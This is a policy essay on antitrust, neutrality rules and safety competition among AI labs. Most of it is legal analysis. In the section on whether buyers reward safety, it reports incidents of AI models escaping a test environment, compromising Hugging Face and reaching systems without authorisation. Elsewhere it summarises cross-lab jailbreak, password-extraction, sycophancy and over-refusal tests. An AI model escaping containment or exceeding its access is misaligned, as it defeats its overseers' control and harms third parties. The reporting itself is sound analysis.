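European antitrust investigations last almost four years on average, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures*. The Commission's interim order against Meta was much faster but still came nearly eight months after the change of terms, whereas Windsurf's cut-off lasted about six weeks. An order as fast as Italy's, which took ten weeks, would have arrived just before the end of the 76 days' notice that OpenAI gave Cursor. Interim orders are also rare, and the Commission had issued only one other since its current powers took effect in 2004, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

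Ribera called the WhatsApp order simple because Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing. An authority could likewise order a lab that withdrew an existing model or raised its price to restore the earlier terms. If the customer had never had the model, as with Claude 4 for Windsurf or Astra for Cursor, there would be no earlier terms to restore, so the authority would have to set the terms itself or order the lab to match what it gave similar customers.

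### The EU's digital rules

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes fixed duties on companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers for listed services, such as search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants. It doesn't require proof that these companies are dominant. Generative AI isn't on the list. In its first review of the DMA, in April 2026, the Commission decided not to add it and argued that broad changes would be premature, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. The next review is due within three years.

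A lab could still come under the act if its chatbot counted as a virtual assistant. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence*, from a law firm that often represents claimants, suggests that ChatGPT or Claude might. ICLE, a research centre usually sceptical of regulation, agrees that a lab would have to fit one of the existing categories, and notes that scholars disagree about how broadly to read them.

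Even then, designation would do little for Cursor. It would apply to the chatbot, not to the model's API, and the act's duty to offer fair and non-discriminatory access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. In June 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be gatekeepers (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Firms can buy Claude and GPT through those clouds, but the duties would fall on Amazon and Microsoft, not on Anthropic or OpenAI.

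The act does more for AI companies that need access to phones. In July 2026 the Commission told Google to give competing assistants the same access to Android features as its own, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. Google has until August 2027 to make most of the changes. Most models don't stay at the frontier that long, though phone features change more slowly.

The Data Act, another EU law, makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. The provider can't require more than two months' notice and must help with the move. From January 12, 2027, it also can't charge for switching. It is arguable whether selling access to a model counts as a cloud service under the act. Either way, the act doesn't entitle a customer to a period of continued supply if its provider drops it.

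### Proposals for a neutrality rule

Existing law leaves a lab without a dominant share mostly free to choose its customers, so some scholars want a neutrality rule that would make providers treat similar customers alike. The most detailed draft, by Ramzanali and Rajan, would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in prices, speed, rate limits, reliability and access to new versions. The quoted phrase comes from the American telecommunications law of 1934. The ban would cover every customer, including those the provider owns or has invested in.

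The draft also bans some practices outright. A provider could not give its affiliates priority when computing capacity is scarce, charge customers for using several models, or use an application firm's confidential business information to compete with that firm. The provider would have to publish its prices, including discounts, and its policies on refusing and prioritising customers. It could still sell faster service at a higher price if anyone could buy it.

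Several exceptions limit the duty. Providers would not have to serve companies that are controlled by foreign adversaries or on American sanctions lists, or do anything that would obstruct compliance with other laws. Another exception, for fraud and security, is misdrafted. Under its literal wording, providers do not have to protect against malicious activity, when the aim was surely to let them do so. A provider that blocked a hacker would probably not be liable anyway, because that isn't unreasonable discrimination.

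Ramzanali and Rajan are sure that the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting back Windsurf's access. That depends on whether a coding tool that OpenAI is about to buy is "similarly situated" to one that stays independent, and the draft doesn't define the term. This gap matters even more for subscriptions. A programmer who pays $200 for personal use and a company that resells tokens to thousands of people are different kinds of customer, so Anthropic could argue that the rule doesn't link their prices.

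The draft has no minimum size or market share either, so a start-up that sold access to a small model would have the same duties as OpenAI. Besanson's alternative, Neutral Inference, would apply only to providers shown by measurable evidence to be gatekeepers. It would require equal service quality within a tolerance, openness about how assistants choose between tools, fair and non-discriminatory terms for similar buyers, and public conditions for access to restricted models. This is better targeted, but deciding which providers are gatekeepers would reopen the dispute over market shares.

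Some proposals go further and treat AI as a common carrier, a business that has to serve everyone who can pay. English courts imposed this duty on innkeepers in the Middle Ages, and American law later imposed similar duties on railways and telephone companies. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a 2025 article by Matt Huber and Holly Buck that proposes requiring providers of large AI systems to offer reasonable rates as well as access. A reasonable-rate rule would stop a provider from charging everyone the same high price, which a neutrality rule allows. To enforce it, though, a regulator would need to know the provider's costs, which change with every new model and chip.

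Ramzanali and Rajan think that Congress should act, because an FTC rule would face lawsuits, court cases would deal with one lab at a time, and labs have little reason to bind themselves. The history of net neutrality supports their concern about agency rules. The communications regulator adopted, repealed and readopted net neutrality rules for internet providers, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. But Congress has been slow to act. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill against self-preferencing that would probably have covered AI models, never reached a vote in the full Senate.

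### Objections to intervening

Barnett thinks it is too early for regulators to act. He compares them with the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Nokia and BlackBerry once looked unbeatable in mobile phones, and Microsoft Office lost much of its lead to Google's free programs. He argues that large companies in AI compete with each other across chips, clouds, models and applications, and that their partnerships let each do what it does best.

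The rapid changes in the labs' market shares support Barnett, and so does the outcome for Cursor, which got OpenAI's models back without a regulator's help. His point about partnerships fits Anthropic and Cursor less well, because both sell a coding agent rather than dividing the work. BlackBerry's decline took years, but an application firm can fail in the months before a better supplier appears. That risk is a good reason for quick interim powers, but a weaker one for permanent rules.

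The Supreme Court's argument in *Trinko* about investment is a more serious objection to a neutrality rule than to ordinary antitrust cases. Labs spend billions on training in the hope of large profits, and might spend less if they had to share the results. The usual reply is that neutrality doesn't cap prices, so a lab could still charge as much as customers would pay, as long as it charged similar customers the same. It would lose only the extra profit from favouring its own application. But a lab that expected that extra profit to be large might sell its best model only inside its own products. The draft by Ramzanali and Rajan applies to labs that offer access to a model and does not clearly require them to offer each new one.

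Critics also doubt that anyone can police quality. The audit described earlier could catch large and lasting discrimination, but it would miss small or brief differences. A rule would therefore need a tolerance, and providers could discriminate within it.

Scarce computing capacity is the hardest practical problem. If a lab can meet only 80% of demand, a rule against favouring its own application doesn't settle how to divide the capacity. The lab could give everyone 80% of what they ask for, but a customer that needs 100 units would then ask for 125. Basing each customer's share on last month's use would prevent that but disadvantage fast-growing start-ups. Selling to the highest bidder formally treats everyone alike, but if Claude Code bid against Cursor, Anthropic would be paying itself for any capacity Claude Code won.

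## Safety competition and who sets the rules for use

Foreclosure could also change how careful the labs are. In safety competition, firms win customers by offering safer models than their rivals, such as ones less likely to leak data, help criminals or ignore their users' instructions. This works only if buyers can tell which model is safer and are free to choose it.

### How foreclosure could weaken or strengthen it

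Application firms are unusually good judges of models. Cursor and Harvey work with several models, and their customers benefit from that experience without having to test models themselves. If the labs drove such firms out, fewer expert buyers would be left to move their spending to a safer supplier. A bank that uses Claude Code can still switch to Codex, but it has to judge the models itself and retrain its programmers.

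Independent firms also build safeguards. A harness can require approval before an agent deletes files, block the agent's access to passwords, or use one lab's model to check the work of another's. A lab has little reason to pay for a competitor's model to look for mistakes in the lab's own application.

On the other hand, a provider that owns the application can see more of what users do. In Codex, OpenAI can close a single account if its user seems to be planning a cyberattack. If the same person uses OpenAI's models through Cursor, OpenAI may have to rely on Cursor to find and block them, or else suspend access for all Cursor users.

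A provider with market power can also be more careful, because it loses fewer customers when it delays a release. Suppose a lab earns $30 a month from each of a million subscribers and spends an extra two months testing a new model. If 10% of subscribers leave for a rival with a newer model and stay away for a year, the lab loses $36 million. If rivals are weak and only 2% leave, it loses $7.2 million.

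But a lab also loses subscribers when it has an accident. If an accident drives away 10% of subscribers when rivals are strong and 2% when they are weak, market power cuts the lab's loss from an accident by the same $28.8 million, which weakens its incentive to prevent one. So the effect of foreclosure on safety depends partly on whether customers react more strongly to delayed models or to accidents.

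Many people in the industry think customers punish lateness more than poor safety. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that commercial pressure could lead labs into a race to the bottom. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that senior employees of several labs signed a statement in July 2026 about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. These employees know that pressure first-hand, but blaming competitors also gives a lab an excuse for not slowing down.

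### Whether buyers reward safety

In Menlo's 2024 survey, companies that changed models gave security and safety as a reason slightly more often than price or performance. That answer could refer to protecting patient records or preventing bioweapons, and most companies probably meant something closer to the first. Anthropic, which presents itself as a careful lab, has since taken the largest share of spending, but its strength in coding alone could explain that.

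Buyers have also pushed labs to loosen safeguards. Anthropic began relaxing some of Fable 5's after customers complained about refusals. Those customers were inconvenienced whenever the model refused a harmless request, while blocking a cyberattack protected someone else. Buyers are therefore likely to pay for safety that protects them and to resent some of the safety that protects others.

Security incidents in the summer of 2026 could have provided a better test. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems, through an internet connection they weren't supposed to have. Ramp's monthly payment records might show whether businesses left OpenAI afterwards. But according to Axios, every major lab had reported security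 incidents by mid-August, so worried customers had no obviously safer lab to move to.

### Labs testing each other's models

Buyers who care about safety need results they can trust, and labs mostly evaluate their own models. In the summer of 2025, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results on August 27. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, and both labs relaxed some filters that would have interfered with the tests (OpenAI, 2025).

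In one of OpenAI's tests, a model's instructions contained a secret password, and a series of prompts tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 got a perfect score. The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept them from making things up but also made them less useful.

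Anthropic's testers worried that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. They also found some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in every model except o3, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that some of OpenAI's models gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

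The results of OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models were of limited use to companies choosing between models, although the labs hoped they would help with that, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each lab knew its own models better and had written many of its tests with them in mind. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 before the results came out, so a company choosing a model that week would have learned little about the newest option.

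The exercise was more useful to the labs. OpenAI's researchers saw how their models behaved in scenarios they had not tested, including some about whistleblowing, and OpenAI said the results broadly supported its research priorities.

### Whether testing survived the cut-off

Anthropic's removal of OpenAI's ordinary access became public on August 1, 2025, 26 days before the two labs published their test results. The cut-off did not stop publication, though the labs may have finished the tests beforehand. Anthropic had promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests but did not explain how this would work for OpenAI, as The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* noted.

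The promise is hard to apply because the same test can serve two purposes. A lab that measures how well Claude resists jailbreaks may be checking a rival's safety or looking for methods to copy into its own model. Anthropic could limit testers to a fixed set of safety questions, but then they could not follow up on surprising results.

The Information reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, that the two labs had later come close to another agreement, a deal to stress-test each other's models. Ehsan (2026), in an article for investors titled *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the talks reached the contract stage before the labs abandoned them for unknown reasons.

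Ehsan suggests that trade secrets, distillation and legal liability could make it harder for labs to test each other's models. Liability is the least obvious obstacle. If a rival's testers warn a lab in writing that its model is dangerous and the lab releases it anyway, people harmed by the model can use the warning in court. A lab that never allows the testing has no such warning on file. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing probably has to be compulsory to last, because a rule for everyone would remove the advantage of staying out.

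Distillation seems easier to solve. A contract could cap the number of requests and require the testers to delete the answers. A team outside both labs could also run the tests. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute were particularly useful for this sort of work.

### What independent researchers can rely on

A university researcher with an ordinary API account is in a weaker position than OpenAI. Testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon requires asking it to, and the researcher's request looks the same as a criminal's. Under its standard terms, Anthropic could suspend the account immediately without owing the researcher anything.

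In March 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith. Some labs have since given approved outsiders more freedom, as OpenAI does through Trusted Access for Cyber. This helps approved researchers, but the lab still decides who they are.

Researchers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their work, as many academics did when Twitter began charging for its API. An AI lab that raised prices or tightened terms to weaken a rival application could harm safety research in the same way. A testing exemption in the standard contract, with a published list of what it covers, would protect researchers more reliably than a statement to journalists.

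### How a usage policy becomes a rule for a sector

Labs also use contracts to decide what people may do with AI. A provider lists forbidden uses in its terms. The application firm accepts the list and has to pass it on to its own customers, because the provider can suspend the firm for what its customers do.

Take Anthropic's ban on using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans", which it kept even in its terms for national security work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of a court opinion. Suppose a software firm sells government agencies a Claude-based tool for searching travel and phone records. The ban would pass down to the person using the tool like this:

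| Who | What the ban requires | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Writes the ban and looks for breaches | Nobody outside the company checks its judgement |
| Software firm | Accepts the ban, repeats it in its contracts and watches how agencies use the tool | Anthropic can cut off the whole firm |
| Agency | Accepts the firm's terms and instructs its staff | The firm can close the agency's account |
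| Analyst | Doesn't run forbidden searches | The tool may refuse the search, and the agency may discipline the analyst |

An analyst might ask the tool for everyone who travelled to any of 50 cities on the day of a protest. The search might be legal, so Anthropic's ban on "mass surveillance" could matter more than the law, and whether the ban applies depends on how Anthropic reads those two words. The software firm could lose its whole business if it guesses wrong, so it has a strong reason to hold analysts to a much stricter rule than the one Anthropic wrote, such as refusing any search that returns more than 100 people. An agency looking for passengers exposed to a disease would run into the same limit.

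This rule applies to every agency that buys the tool and to the customers of any other firm that handles the ban the same way. By Menlo's figures, a clause in Anthropic's standard terms covers applications that account for 55% of companies' spending on model access. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all adopted the same clause, it would cover about 95%.

Nobody votes on these rules, and private arbitration keeps disputes about them out of public view. But the labs can write them in weeks, while Congress may take years to act or never act. Usage policies can also apply across borders, which national laws usually don't.

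A lab's rules are weaker when its customers can easily leave, because a firm that objects to a ban can move to a lab without it or to an open-weight model. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Amodei has argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because developers can't withdraw access or update the safeguards after release. Supporters of open-weight models count this as an advantage, since no company can control who uses them or how. Critics of the closed labs, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, suspect that rules against open models would mainly protect those labs from competition.

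If an application firm can't easily replace Claude, Anthropic can enforce a ban on surveillance, but the same dependence also lets it overcharge the firm or favour Claude Code. Measures that make switching easier, such as routers and better open-weight models, weaken Anthropic's power to do all three.

### The Pentagon's refusal

The US Department of Defense is a big enough buyer to reject a provider's rules. It signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare".

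In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

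Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary.

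On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

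Each side could refuse the other's terms. Anthropic kept its two bans and lost a contract worth less than 1% of the roughly $30 billion a year it was earning in early 2026. The department gave up Claude but remained free to use AI for any lawful purpose. If the dispute had ended there, it would have been an ordinary failed negotiation.

The designation went further, because it also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, even if they were happy with Anthropic's terms. This gives the Pentagon more power over usage rules than an application firm, which can withdraw only its own business. If the ruling stands, any lab that insists on a similar ban risks losing the contractors too, and may decide that the ban is not worth the lost business.

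Application firms have reason to share the department's stated fear, because a customer that depends on a hosted model can't stop the supplier from changing it. Anthropic quietly weakened Fable 5 for some customers three months after the designation. A contract could reduce the risk by fixing the model version for an agreed period, or by letting the buyer run the model on its own computers.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

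If being careful puts a lab at a competitive disadvantage, the labs could agree to be careful together. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind chair Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. On September 18, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on behalf of all the companies' paying US subscribers.

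AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue the companies made an illegal agreement and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They don't object to a lab slowing down on its own, or to the labs asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. By that standard, Anthropic's November decision to delay training its next model would be lawful if Anthropic made it alone.

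Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, so the plaintiffs first have to show that there was an agreement. In *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint that relied mainly on phone companies' similar behavior, and four executives can praise the same idea without having agreed to anything. But Altman also wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work, which the plaintiffs can present as a sign that the companies meant to act together.

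If the labs acted by agreement, safety may be a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because, under the Sherman Act, competition is presumed to be good for the public and competitors may not decide otherwise. The labs could answer that they want to keep a dangerous product off the market until it is ready, which is closer to a safety standard than to a price rule. A court would probably want evidence of a specific danger and a time limit on the delay.

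The potential cost is large because American courts triple the damages in antitrust cases. If 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes each subscription worth 5% less, they lose $10 million a month. A year's slowdown would cause $120 million in losses, which could cost the companies $360 million after tripling.

Some kinds of cooperation between labs carry much less antitrust risk than others. Felstead's list includes testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, setting technical standards and agreeing to pause. Testing and incident reports leave each lab free to sell what it likes, so they are less risky than a joint pause, which directly limits what customers can buy. The labs also have little official guidance, because in 2024 the two American antitrust agencies withdrew the joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they had kept for more than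 20 years. Amodei has asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the three labs jointly refused to supply a rival application, each would normally be tempted to supply it anyway. A shared standard for which customers are safe to supply could remove that temptation, since a firm that failed the standard would lose all three suppliers at once.

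A similar dispute reached the Supreme Court in 1961. Radiant Burners complained that the American Gas Association had denied its gas heater a seal of approval. Gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas to homes that used the heater. Radiant Burners said the association's tests were not objective and had been influenced by makers of competing heaters. The Court let the case go ahead because a group of companies can't legally agree to shut a competitor's product out of the market, even if the competitor is very small. The labs' standards body would face less legal risk if its tests were public and people from outside the three labs ran them.

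### Refusing a customer under a neutrality rule

A neutrality rule would be meant to stop a lab from using safety as an excuse to refuse a rival, but it could also make the lab hesitate to refuse a dangerous customer. The size of that effect depends on whether the rule requires equal treatment of customers or of uses.

A rule on how labs treat customers, such as the draft by Ramzanali and Rajan, would probably leave most usage policies alone. Anthropic could ban mass surveillance as long as it banned it for every similar customer and in its own products. The rule would not have forced Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms. But a private security company might have used it to seek the looser terms Anthropic had already given national security agencies, by arguing that it was a similar customer.

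A rule requiring AI providers to serve any lawful request would be much more drastic. Phone companies have a similar duty, since they must connect a lawful call whatever the callers plan to discuss. For AI, the rule would in effect make Hegseth's "any lawful use" the standard contract term for everyone. Some supporters of treating AI as a common carrier might welcome that, because it would leave decisions about acceptable uses to legislators. But the law does not yet cover many dangerous uses of AI, and until it did, labs would have to help with them.

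Even a rule about customers would make refusals more expensive. Suppose a small application firm brings a lab $5,000 a year in profit, and the lab estimates a 1% chance that the firm's users will cause $10 million of harm. If the lab would bear a tenth of that harm through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, it expects to lose $10,000 by serving the firm, so it refuses. Now suppose a neutrality rule lets the firm sue, with a 10% chance of costing the lab $100,000. Refusing then costs the lab $15,000 on average, including the lost profit, so it keeps the customer even though the expected harm to everyone is $100,000.

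The rule could avoid this by protecting refusals that follow published criteria, if the lab applies the same criteria to its own applications. If that protection cut the chance of a costly lawsuit to 2%, refusing would cost the lab $7,000, and it would turn the firm away again. A lab would find it harder to use the protection to shut out a healthy competitor, because it would need a published reason that did not also apply to its own products, such as Claude Code or Codex.

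A lab that thinks a customer is carrying out a cyberattack has to be able to suspend the account within minutes and settle any dispute later. But a wrongly suspended application firm can lose its own customers within days, so it needs a quick review by someone outside the lab. The reviewer would sometimes have to see evidence that the lab can't show the firm, because revealing how the lab detects attacks would help attackers avoid being caught.
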